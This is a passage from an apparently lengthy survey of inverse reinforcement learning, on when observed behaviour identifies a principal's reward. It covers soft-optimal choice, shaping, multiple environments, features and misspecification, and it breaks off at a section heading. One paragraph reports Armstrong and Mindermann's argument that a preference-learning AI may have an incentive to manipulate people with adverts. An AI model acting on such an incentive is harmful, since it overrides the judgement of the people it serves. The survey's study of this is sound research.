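When the environments were about equally different, taking them in turn worked almost as well as choosing. Choosing helped much more when they were unevenly different, because a learner that takes them in turn keeps going back to environments where it can learn little more. In a set of 100 mazes, choosing from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. Choosing from the start has no theoretical guarantee, because the proof requires the first phase. The proof shows that the loss then falls roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations.

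Villin and colleagues' learner often chose mazes in which the principal could not reach any goal. Such mazes had been useless to Kleine Buening and colleagues' random learner. A soft-optimal principal who cannot reach a goal chooses evenly among its moves, which shows that all the squares within reach have the same reward. A perfectly optimal principal would be indifferent there and could do anything, so the learner could conclude much less from its behavior.

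The guarantee also covers environments outside the set, but with an extra loss that more demonstrations cannot reduce. This loss comes from directions in weight space about which the available environments provide no information. If every maze in the set has walls around the same square, the learner will never find out what that square is worth, and the loss could be large in a new maze where the square is open.

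## Noisy choices: recovering rewards from action probabilities, 2021 to 2026

A principal who always picks the best option reveals which option is best but not by how much. Soft-optimal choices reveal both, because the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its value. Suppose the tenant chooses each year among flats A (3,0), B (2,2) and C (0,3), and takes flat x with probability proportional to exp(w·x/τ), where τ is the noise level. With weights of (4,3) and τ = 1, the tenant takes A in 11.8% of years, B in 87.6% and C in 0.6%.

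The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference in value divided by τ:

log(p_B/p_A) = w·(B − A)/τ = 2/τ

log(p_C/p_B) = w·(C − B)/τ = −5/τ

A learner who has watched long enough to know the probabilities therefore has two linear equations for the two unknowns u = w/τ:

−u₁ + 2u₂ = 2/τ

−2u₁ + u₂ = −5/τ

Subtracting twice the first equation from the second gives −3u₂ = −9/τ, so u = (4,3)/τ. One menu is enough to find the ratio 3/4 exactly, which no finite number of strict choices could do. With d features, the learner needs options whose differences span all d dimensions. If every flat has the same rent, the weight on rent is still unknown.

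The learner can't separate the noise level from the scale of the weights. A tenant with weights (8,6) and τ = 2 has the same choice probabilities as one with weights (4,3) and τ = 1. This doesn't matter for predicting the same tenant's choices from new menus, as long as the noise level stays the same. But if one tenant's estimated weights are twice another's, the learner can't tell whether the first tenant cares twice as much about flats or chooses with half the noise.

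All the extra information comes from choices that are not the best. After 1,000 years of observations with τ = 1, the learner knows the difference between B and A to within about 0.1, but the difference between B and C only to within about 0.4, because the tenant has taken C only about six times. If τ falls to 1/2, the tenant takes C about once in 22,000 years. As τ approaches zero, the expected wait for a choice other than B grows without limit, and the learner can again tell only that the weights lie in the wedge that makes B optimal.

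### One policy leaves one free number per state

In an MDP, the soft-optimal principal maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards plus τ times the entropy of the action probabilities at each step. Let Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s and continuing in the same way, and V(s) the value of being in s. Then

V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/τ), summed over the actions

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ)

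Since Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state, taking logarithms gives the reward:

r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The learner knows everything on the right except V. Cao and colleagues prove that V can be any function of the state at all. To see why, pick any function v, put it in place of V in the formula and call the resulting reward r. Substituting r into the equation for the value gives

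τ log Σ exp((r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)])/τ) = τ log Σ π(a|s) exp(v(s)/τ) = v(s)

because the action probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the value equation for r. No other function does, because each round of substitution brings any two candidates closer by at least a factor of γ, as Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves. It follows that v is the value function of r, and π is its soft-optimal policy.

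In the three-state example, an exactly optimal policy revealed only the signs of the six losses from suboptimal actions. The action probabilities of a soft-optimal policy determine the sizes of all six. The only remaining ambiguity is potential shaping, which leaves the three state values free.

If the learner knows that the reward depends only on the state, even this can disappear. Let the rewards be (0, 0.4, 1) again, with γ = τ = 1/2. The same three moves are open from every state, so a state's value is its reward plus a constant, and the log-ratio of two moves' probabilities is γ/τ times the difference between the rewards of their destinations. The principal goes to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 19%, 29% and 52%. The log-ratios relative to state 1 are 0.4 for state 2 and 1 for state 3, which equal the differences between the rewards. The learner can now work out how states 1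 and 2 compare from a single policy in a single environment.

Without that knowledge, the learner could also choose v = 0. The rewards for the three moves are then −0.83, −0.63 and −0.33 in every state, which describes a principal who prefers the third move wherever it leads. If the third move started leading to state 1 instead, the principal who wants to be in state 3 would make it 29% of the time, while the one who likes the move itself would still make it 52% of the time.

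Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward can be identified up to a constant exactly when, for every non-constant function of the state, there is at least one state where the function's expected value at the next step depends on the action. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an extreme failure, in which the next state is uniformly random whatever the principal does. Even if one state is worth 10 more than the others, the principal chooses evenly among its actions, as it would if all the rewards were equal.

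Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a neural-network method from 2017, is designed to learn a split of the observed log-probabilities into reward and potential. Kang shows that the split is correct if the reward depends only on the state, the transitions are deterministic and suitably connected, the data cover those transitions, and training reaches its exact solution. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity can return.

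### A second environment or discount factor

Observing the principal at a second discount factor can show whether the reward is for a move or for the state it leads to. In the three-state example, suppose the learner also observes the principal with a discount factor of 0.9. If the reward is for being in state 3, the log-ratio of the probabilities of going to state 3 and going to state 1 rises from 1 to 1.8, because later rewards count for more. If the reward is for the move itself, the log-ratio stays at 1.

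To show that nothing else remains ambiguous, suppose two different rewards fit both policies. Let h be the difference between their value functions under γ, and h′ the difference under γ′. The formula for the reward then requires, for every state s and destination s′,

h(s) − γh(s′) = h′(s) − γ′h′(s′)

Rearranging gives h(s) − h′(s) = γh(s′) − γ′h′(s′). The left side depends only on s and the right side only on s′, so both equal some constant c. In every state, then, h − h′ = c and γh − γ′h′ = c. Since γ and γ′ differ, these two equations have one solution, so h and h′ are each constant across states and the two rewards can differ only by a constant.

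Cao and colleagues prove the general version, for any two environments or discount factors where the corresponding equations force one of the two functions to be constant. With n states and k actions there are nk equations and 2n unknowns, so this usually happens when the actions have varied effects. Amin and Singh's learner, which observed exact choices, needed more environments to reach greater precision. With noisy choices, two are typically enough if the learner knows the action probabilities and the noise level.

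Rolland and colleagues turned the condition into a test that a computer can run. Let P_a and P′_a be the transition matrices of action a in the two environments. For each action, write the block

[ I − γP_a   I − γ′P′_a ]

and stack the blocks on top of each other. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix, its number of linearly independent rows, is 2n − 1. If only the discount factor changes, it is enough to stack the differences between the transition matrix of one action and those of the others, and check that the rank is n − 1. This is the same as Cao and colleagues' condition for a state-only reward.

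In 100 random trials with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, the highest possible. In a grid with 100 squares, changing either the discount factor or the chance of a random step (from 40% to 20%) was enough. But two environments can pass the test and still be too similar to be useful. Cao and colleagues point out that the equations are then badly conditioned, so small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the reward. When the transition matrices are also estimates, Rolland and colleagues require the second-smallest singular value of the stacked matrix to exceed ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where k is the number of actions and ε bounds the error in each transition matrix. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, this threshold is about 2.5ε.

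Some rewards cannot be identified however many environments the learner sees. If actions don't affect part of the state, such as the weather, a bonus for every sunny day adds the same amount to every policy's total reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is then never identifiable, even up to a constant. Their examples include a standard model of a firm that invests under random changes in productivity. The model has 400 states, so identifying the reward requires a rank of 799, but two firms facing different amounts of randomness gave a rank of only 552.

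The learner could still predict what a firm would do with much more randomness. To check such a prediction, Rolland and colleagues add the new environment's equations to the stacked matrix. If the rank rises by exactly n, observing the principal there would add no information about the reward, so every reward that fits the old behaviour also gives the right policy in the new environment. In a windy grid, four principals with different wind patterns were enough to predict behaviour under any other pattern, although the reward remained ambiguous.

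In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove that a learner must know the reward up to a constant to predict correctly after every small change in the transition probabilities. Two small changes can be chosen so that any other error in the reward leads to a wrong prediction under at least one of them.

In a game, the other players are part of each player's environment. If the others change how they play and one player adapts, the learner can observe that player in a second environment without having to create one, as long as that player's reward doesn't depend directly on what the others do.

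### Behaviour near a deadline

A deadline has a similar effect to a second environment, because the principal's rewards stay the same while the number of steps left changes. On the last step, nothing follows except any known final payment, so the action probabilities reflect immediate rewards alone. The probabilities at earlier steps then show how much the principal cares about where it ends up.

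Kim and colleagues analyzed reward recovery for deterministic transitions. In this case, the probability of each path from a given start is proportional to exp(total reward/τ), so τ times the log-ratio of two paths' probabilities equals the difference between their total rewards. Each total is a sum of rewards for individual states and actions, and the learner can solve for these individual rewards up to a constant if there are enough different paths.

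Whether behaviour identifies the rewards depends on the lengths of the cycles in the decision process. Suppose a commuter must alternate between home and the office. Without discounting, adding 1 to every reward at home and subtracting 1 from every reward at the office changes the total by the same amount for all paths with the same start and length, so behaviour cannot reveal the change. If the commuter can also stay at home for a day, paths of the same length can contain different numbers of days at home, and the ambiguity disappears. Kim and colleagues prove that when every state and action can be reached from every other, the rewards are identified for all sufficiently long horizons exactly when no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. They advise neuroscientists who want to infer a mouse's preferences to use a maze in which the mouse can stay still.

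Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions, provided the actions are varied enough. In both cases, the learner must watch many runs to the end and record how the action probabilities change as the deadline approaches. The reward must also stay the same over time. If it can change from step to step, every state again has a free value at every step, including the last.

### Knowing the features

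If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the learner can often find the weights from a single policy. The changes that shaping can make to the reward form an n-dimensional space, and the rewards that d independent features can produce form a d-dimensional space. If the two spaces meet only at zero, only one set of weights fits. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour check this condition by comparing ranks. It can hold only if n + d is at most nk, the dimension of the space of all possible rewards.

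Suppose a tenant has one flat in town and another in the country, and decides each year whether to stay or move. The discount factor is 1/2 and τ = 1. The learner observes that the tenant moves in half of the years that begin in town and in a fifth of those that begin in the country. The learner has four unknown rewards to recover, one for each pair of flat and action, but only two observed probabilities, so the rewards are not identified.

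Now suppose the learner knows that the reward has only two features, with weight c for a year that begins in the country and weight m for moving in either direction. Staying in town is worth zero. Let D be the value of being in the country minus the value of being in town. The log-ratio of moving to staying is

in town: m + D/2 = log(0.5/0.5) = 0

in the country: m − D/2 = log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39

Adding the equations gives m = −0.69, and subtracting them gives D = 1.39. The formula for the reward, applied to staying in each flat, gives

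0 = log 0.5 + V(town)/2

c = log 0.8 + V(country)/2

Subtracting the first from the second gives c = log 1.6 + D/2 = 1.16. The tenant values a year in the country at 1.16, and moving lowers the tenant's reward by 0.69.

The features help because there are so few of them. If moving to the country and moving back can have different weights, there are three features, and D is free again because 2 + 3 is more than 4. Each value of D then gives a different explanation of the same behaviour. The last column of the table shows how often each tenant would try to leave town if half of all attempts to move failed and the reward for moving applied whether or not the attempt succeeded.

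| Explanation | Year in the country | Moving to the country | Moving back | Tries to leave town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cost in both directions | 1.16 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 44% |
| Moving to the country is free | 0.47 | 0 | −1.39 | 50% |
| Both flats are equally good | 0 | 0.47 | −1.86 | 54% |

In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to problems with a deadline. They compute every change to the reward that would leave the policy the same, then keep only those that the features can produce. Both steps use ordinary linear algebra, and testing whether a reward is identified up to a constant takes time polynomial in the size of the problem.

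In Shehab and colleagues' five-by-five grid with a horizon of 15 steps, the learner could identify the reward up to a constant. Adding a wall that forced the principal to start by walking up the left-hand column made this impossible, because some changes to the rewards in that column had no effect on behaviour. They then assumed that the reward depended only on the distances to a burger restaurant and a charging station. With this assumption, the learner could again identify the reward up to a constant in all four arrangements of the landmarks that they tried, and in three of them it could identify the constant too. The constant remains ambiguous when the landmarks are in opposite corners, for example, because the two distances then always add up to 8, so equal weights on them produce a constant reward.

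Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features can also make it identifiable when no number of environments could. In the investment model, Rolland and colleagues used sales, existing capital and new investment as the features. The extended version of their matrix for two firms then had a rank of 803, the highest possible (2 × 400 + 3), so only the true weights of (1, 1, −1) fit. Productivity still changed on its own, but the assumption ruled out arbitrary bonuses for it.

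### Fixing one payoff by assumption

Economists have studied the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. In their version, each action has a payoff that the researcher wants to estimate plus a random shock that only the principal sees, and the principal makes no mistakes, always taking the action with the highest total value. The tenant who takes flat C once in 170 years may have had a good reason that the researcher can't see. Kang proves that if the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the entropy-regularised model, so researchers can't distinguish the two models from any record of states and actions.

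Economists were the first to find that choice probabilities don't fully determine rewards. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that one number per state remains free. The usual remedy, which Kang traces to their paper and to John Rust's 1994 work, is to fix the payoff of one action in every state. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, that action is replacing the engine.

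If the anchor action a₀ has a payoff of zero, the formula for the reward becomes

V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − τ log π(a₀|s)

where the average is over the states that follow a₀. The learner knows everything in this equation except V. It has a unique solution, which then gives the reward for every other action.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because every soft-optimal policy still fits some reward that satisfies it. This is true of the environment the learner has observed, but predictions for a new one can depend on the choice of anchor. In the example with two flats, an economist might assume that staying put is worth zero in both, which gives the last row of the table. If the tenant has the same cost of moving in both directions, the economist correctly describes all past behaviour but predicts that the tenant will try to leave town 54% of the time when half of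 the moves fail, instead of the correct 44%. So when transition probabilities change, the anchor has to be true, and behaviour in the old environment can't confirm that it is.

### Constraints bring the ambiguity back

Entropy leaves so little ambiguity about the reward because it makes the principal use every action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour model the principal as choosing an occupancy measure μ to maximise r·μ − f(μ), where f is a known convex function. The rewards that fit an observed μ are the gradient of f at μ plus any vector in the normal cone at μ to the polytope of feasible occupancy measures. Without f, they are just the vectors in that cone. With entropy, f becomes infinitely steep as the probability of any action approaches zero, so every action keeps a positive probability and μ stays off the polytope's faces. The normal cone then contains only the directions of potential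 shaping.

When a constraint binds, the principal's choice again lies on a face of the feasible set. In one of their examples, a single state has two actions, worth 0 and 2, and τ = 1. The principal would take the second action 88% of the time, but a safety rule limits it to 75%. The log-ratio of the two action probabilities is therefore log 3, or 1.10, instead of 2. A learner who knows about the rule can conclude only that the second action is better by at least 1.10. A learner who doesn't know about it will estimate the difference as 1.10 and underestimate how often the principal would take the second action if the rule were lifted.

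Other choices of f can have the same effect without any rule. If f is half the sum of the squared probabilities, the same principal takes the second action every time, as it would for any difference of at least 1. Rolland and colleagues state that their results hold for any strongly convex function in place of entropy. The function in this example is strongly convex, but the principal's choices no longer identify the reward up to shaping, so the claim also requires that the principal take every action with positive probability.

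### How quickly the estimates improve

All these results assume that the action probabilities are known, but in practice the learner must estimate them from a limited number of runs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2023 bound on the number of runs is proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the largest acceptable loss. With ten features between −1 and 1, 95% confidence and an acceptable loss of 0.1 per step, the bound is about 19,000 runs.

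In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that when rewards are linear in known features, the part of the error that comes from limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is now the number of runs. Earlier guarantees for this kind of error gave only a 1/√n rate. The error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the principal's and the learner's distributions over paths. The results also cover continuous states and actions, such as positions and speeds, and do not require the principal to visit every state.

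The squared error in the weights also shrinks as 1/n, and no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors when transitions are deterministic and the model is correct. But this error counts each direction according to how strongly it affects the observed behaviour. For the tenant choosing among three flats, it counts the comparison between A and B much more than the comparison with C. If all flats have the same rent, an error in the weight on rent adds nothing to the measured error, so the bound can be very small while that weight is completely wrong.

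Random transitions make estimation harder. A common approach chooses values that minimise the squared difference between the two sides of the value equation, using the next state that happened to follow each action. Kang shows that this adds γ² times the variance of the next state's value to the average squared difference. If the next state is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2 and γ = 1/2, even the correct values have an average squared difference of 0.25. More data doesn't remove this penalty, which biases the estimate towards wrong values that vary less from state to state. Seeing two independent outcomes of the same action would solve the problem, but a log of past behaviour contains only one. In 2025, Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues proposed a method that estimates the penalty and subtracts it.

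### The assumed form of the noise

The strength of these results depends on knowing exactly how the noise works. Suppose the tenant with weights (4,3) takes the best flat 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. The probabilities are then 5% for A, 90% for B and 5% for C, from which a learner can infer only that B is best. A learner who wrongly assumes soft-optimal choice calculates two log-ratios of log 18 and concludes that the weights are (2.89, 2.89). These weights fit the observed choices perfectly, so more of the same data would only make the learner more confident. But if the tenant must choose between flat A and trying for B with the unreliable landlord, the learner expects the tenant to try for B 81% of the time, while the tenant takes A 90% of the time.

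One reply is that the learner can test the assumption when there are more observations than unknowns. Suppose the menu also has a flat scoring (1,1), and the tenant takes each of the three inferior flats one time in 30. The choices of A and C now imply weights of (3.30, 3.30), which would make the tenant take the new flat only about one time in 800, so the assumption is clearly wrong. Observing a principal in two environments can provide a similar test, because Cao and colleagues' equations may have no solution. A deadline can too, because Shehab and colleagues show that some patterns of change over time are not soft-optimal for any fixed reward.

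The learner cannot test the assumed noise model with a single environment, no deadline and an unrestricted reward. Cao and colleagues proved that, in this setting, any policy that gives every action a positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward. This holds even if the payoff of an anchor action is fixed. To test the noise model, the learner has to restrict the reward or observe more environments.

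Another reply is to seek only the closest match to the principal's behaviour that the learner's reward class allows. The 2026 guarantees of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour hold even if the principal is not soft-optimal for any reward in that class. In that case, the learner's behaviour approaches the closest match, and its weights approach those that produce it. For the tenant who picks at random 10% of the time, weights of (2.89, 2.89) match the tenant's behaviour exactly on the original menu.

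## When it is unknown how the principal decides, 2016 to 2026

Every method so far relies on a known rule that turns weights into choices, with at most the noise level unknown. People don't follow any such rule closely. They misjudge odds, put things off and stick to habits, and because these mistakes are systematic, more data does not average them out. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner can find out if it must infer the rule as well as the reward.

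Armstrong and Mindermann call the principal's decision rule a planner. It is a function p that takes a reward R and returns a policy, and it includes all of the principal's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the learner has the best possible behavioural data, the principal's complete policy. The learner can therefore already predict every action and only has to determine which pair produced the policy.

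### One policy, many explanations

Every reward belongs to some compatible pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns π. Here are four explanations of why the tenant chooses B from flats A (3,0), B (2,2) and C (0,3).

| Planner | Weights | What a learner with these weights would choose for the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best flat | (4,3) | B |
| Takes the worst flat | (−4,−3) | C |
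| Takes B whatever it is worth | (1,0) | A |
| Takes B whatever it is worth | (0,0) | Any of them |

All four explanations predict the tenant's choice correctly, but they lead to very different advice. A learner that adopts the second explanation infers that the tenant is trying to avoid quiet and light and failing badly. To help the tenant, it picks C, the worst flat under the true weights.

The second explanation is available for every principal, however biased. Any planner p has a negative, −p, defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R therefore gives p(R), which is π. If p maximises reward, −p minimises it, and if p plans with human biases, −p responds to any reward as that biased human would respond to its negative.

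Observing the principal in more environments, as Amin and Singh proposed, cannot separate (p, R) from (−p, −R), because both pairs produce the same choice in every environment.

A learner that cannot rule out any reward risks at least half of the largest possible regret, whatever it does. Suppose it recommends flat A, which is worth 12 under the weights (4,3). Its regret is 14 − 12 = 2 if those weights are correct, and 12 − 9 = 3 if the weights are (−4,−3). The two regrets add up to 5, the gap between the best and worst flats, as they would for any recommendation, so at least one of them must be half the gap or more. The same argument works for policies, using the reward with the widest gap between the best and worst policies. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals.

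### Why simplicity does not settle it

When many explanations fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Their argument has four steps.

1. A program for any compatible pair becomes a program for π with one short addition, an instruction to apply p to R. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than π.
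2. Short additions to a program for π produce several absurd pairs. One combines a planner that always returns π with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for everything else. These pairs are therefore among the simplest.
3. A pair that matches human judgements of a person's biases is probably a good deal longer, because it contains information that π does not.
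4. Even if the learner somehow excluded the absurd pairs, two minus signs would turn the right pair into its opposite at almost no cost in length.

The third step is a conjecture. The other three hold for any programming language in which the additions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture by citing an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for chocolate and for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument, so whether a pair is "reasonable" depends partly on who is judging.

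The "almost no cost" in the fourth step could still affect the odds substantially. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability of an explanation, so a pair of minus signs that took ten bits would change the odds by a factor of about 1,000. But this favours the right pair only if it happens to be the shorter one. Which pair is shorter may depend on whether the language has a built-in command for finding a maximum or a minimum, and that is not evidence about the tenant.

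Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains under two measures that count running time as well as length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex does not remove it either, because a learner could use one absurd planner-reward pair in some states and another in the rest.

### Assumptions about people and evidence beyond behaviour

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they compare the result to David Hume's claim that no description of what is can establish what ought to be.

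The learner can exclude many possible weights by assuming only that the tenant does better, by the tenant's own standards, than someone who picks a flat at random. A random pick has average features of (5/3, 5/3), so the choice of B implies that w₁ + w₂ is positive. This excludes the weights (−4, −3) and (0, 0), but leaves a 180-degree range of directions, compared with 37 degrees if the tenant never errs. If the assumption holds on every menu, new menus can narrow the range further. Assuming fixed weights on quiet and light also helps, because a reward for "whatever the tenant does" is generally not a weighted sum of these features and is therefore excluded.

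Some researchers take stronger assumptions from psychology. Evans and colleagues, for example, built planners that discount the future hyperbolically, a bias that makes people give in to temptations they had planned to resist. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data in 2019, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that the attempt ran into significant practical difficulties.

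Another reply is to examine the principal's internal workings. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a hand that loses only if Bob has both of the remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has them. She is perfectly rational in both cases, but the two rewards are exact opposites.

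If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to find out what she is after. A program that estimates the chance of winning from the cards, and calls when that chance is above a half, is after the money. One that estimates it from Bob's behaviour, and calls when it is below a half, is after Bob. This works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and the parts of a human brain have no such labels. Most observers would instead watch Alice play a hand in which she can see Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but only because the observers already assume a lot about how people act on what they want.

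The problem gets worse when the learner can influence the principal. Suppose the learner shows someone a manipulative advert and the person buys the product. Either the person is rational and wanted it, or the advert overrode their judgement and their wants are unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a learner that assigns the first explanation a low probability may have an incentive to manipulate. If the induced want is easy enough to satisfy, a small chance that it is genuine can outweigh the expected harm.

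### Which ambiguities are harmless

If the learner does know the planner, the remaining ambiguity about the reward depends on the data. Under Skalse and colleagues' test, the data suffice for a given use despite this ambiguity if every change to the reward that leaves the data the same also leaves the result the same.

The table compares four kinds of data, assuming an unlimited amount of each and an unchanged environment. "Redistribution" means moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

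| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same | Enough to find a best policy? | Enough to rank all policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact choices, with every optimal action visible | Any that keep the same actions optimal | Yes | No |
| Soft-optimal choices | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of stretches of behaviour | Always positive rescaling, and sometimes other changes that preserve the order | Not always | Not always |
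| Total reward of every possible run | Shaping with zero potential at the start, and changes to moves that never occur | Yes | Yes |

The ranking matters when the best option is unavailable. Weights of (4,3) and (2,3) both make B the best flat, but the first pair puts A second and the other puts C second. If someone else rents B, a learner who saw only exact choices does not know whether to recommend A or C. A learner also needs the ranking if its planning method may not find the best policy, as is true of many methods. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that two rewards rank all policies in the same way exactly when they differ by shaping, redistribution and positive rescaling. Soft-optimal choices leave only shaping and redistribution ambiguous, so they always reveal the ranking.

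Error-free comparisons can be less informative than noisy ones. If someone always correctly says that X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, we still can't tell whether Y is better than a coin toss between X and Z. Noisy comparisons can reveal how much better one option is than another, just as soft-optimal choices do.

A change in the transition probabilities can make a harmless ambiguity harmful. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example on a slippery grid whose edges wrap around. A principal who tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other directions work similarly. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of the three rightward moves, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal.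 Both rewards give the opposite amounts for leftward moves and 0 for moves straight up or down.

Trying to go right earns an average of 1 under either reward, trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0. On the slippery grid, the principal therefore acts, and should act, the same way under both rewards. If the grid is no longer slippery and every move goes straight, going right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second. A learner that has the second reward when the first is correct will then keep going left. The problem arises because rewards depend on where a move ends up, as in the earlier example of an action with two equally likely outcomes.

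### Which errors in the model of choice are tolerable

In the slippery grid, the learner had the right model of the principal, but the environment changed later. A learner can make the same mistake without any change if it observes the principal on a slippery grid but believes the grid is dry. Skalse and Abate study in two papers how wrong the learner's model can be before the learned reward becomes unreliable.

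| The learner's error | What is still guaranteed |
|---|---|
| Wrong noise level | The ranking of all policies |
| Assumes Ramachandran and Amir's noise model, but the principal's noise has another form | The best policies, provided the principal takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
| Assumes exact optimality, but the principal departs from it | Nothing |
| Wrong discount factor | Nothing, however small the error |
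| Wrong transition probabilities | Nothing, however small the error |

The earlier tenant who takes B in 90% of years and otherwise picks another flat at random fits the second row, because soft-optimal choice is the same as Ramachandran and Amir's model when there is only one decision. The learner's equal weights correctly make B the best flat, but they rank A and C equally, although A is worth 12 and C only 9.

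The two noise models differ when decisions span many steps, and the guarantee in the second row does not extend to the entropy-based model. A principal who values entropy may most often choose an action slightly worse than the best one because the worse action keeps more options open.

A small error in the discount factor matters most when large rewards at different times nearly cancel. Suppose a bank offers 900 now in return for 1,000 next year. To a borrower with a discount factor of 0.90, the money is worth 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0. The borrower also likes dealing with this bank, which adds 5. If the noise level is 5, the borrower takes the loan 73% of the time. A learner that knows the noise level can correctly infer from this that the whole offer is worth 5. But if the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.89, it values the money at 10 and concludes that dealing with the bank is worth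 −5 to the borrower instead of 5.

The 2024 paper measures such errors as a distance from 0 to 1, where 0 means two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 means they rank them in opposite ways. Almost all pairs of unrelated rewards have a distance close to 0.5. Skalse and Abate prove that if a model of choice is unaffected by shaping, no error in the discount factor is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5, unless actions have no effect on the next state. They prove the same for errors in the transition probabilities if the model is unaffected by redistribution. In 2022, they had expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a similar ranking.

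Small errors in the observed policy can be just as serious. At a noise level of 1, tenants with weights of (0.004, 0.003) and (−0.004, −0.003) both choose almost evenly among the three flats, and no flat's probability differs by more than 0.2 percentage points between them. A learner whose estimates of these probabilities are off by that much can confuse one tenant with the other. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size does not solve this, because most of a reward's size may come from shaping, which has no effect on behaviour.

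These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and a restricted set of rewards can be much safer. In the three-state example with soft-optimal choices and rewards on states alone, a learner with the wrong γ multiplies every difference between the rewards by the same number, which is harmless. Skalse and Abate suggest such restrictions as a way around their theorems, provided the true reward satisfies them. In 2021, Chan and colleagues tested many models from behavioural psychology in experiments and found that wrong models could cause large errors in the reward, but that the errors shrank as the models improved.

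### Unknown beliefs and missing features

Alice's poker hand shows why the learner may need to know the principal's beliefs. Suppose calling wins or loses 100, and Alice thinks she will win with probability q. If each unit of money is worth v to her, calling has an expected value of 100v(2q − 1), and folding is worth 0. Her call therefore shows only that v and 2q − 1 have the same sign. The learner can infer that she wants the money if it knows that q is above a half, but without q it learns nothing about the sign of v.

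Beliefs also change with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on modelling people's mistakes generally treats their policy as fixed, and studies a principal who is still learning. Someone new to a city may rent a noisy flat because they have not yet found the quiet streets. An observer who treats this as a settled choice will underestimate how much they value quiet.

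Missing features can do even more damage, because they can make wrong weights fit perfectly. Suppose the tenant also cares about rent. The weights are 4 on quiet, 3 on light and −1 on each hundred euros of monthly rent. In this city, every point of quiet adds 500 euros to the rent, and the learner does not record rents. Apart from a constant, the value of a flat to the tenant is

4 × quiet + 3 × light − 5 × quiet = −1 × quiet + 3 × light

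The learner infers weights of (−1,3) and concludes that the tenant dislikes quiet. These weights predict every choice in the city. If the tenant's choices are soft-optimal with a known noise level, no other weights fit them.

| Flat | Features | Value with the city's rents | Value if all rents are equal | Value according to the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3,0) | −3 | 12 | −3 |
| B | (2,2) | 4 | 14 | 4 |
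| C | (0,3) | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The error appears when the tenant moves to a building where all the flats have the same rent. The tenant would now choose B, but the learner still recommends C, the worst of the three.

If a missing feature changes by b for each unit of a recorded one, and the principal gives the missing feature a weight of v, the learner's estimate for the recorded feature is wrong by vb. The error disappears only if the principal does not care about the missing feature or if that feature is unrelated to the recorded ones. The private shocks in the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey do not solve this problem, because the standard version assumes that the shocks are independent of the recorded features, and rent is not independent of quiet.

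### Acting for the worst case

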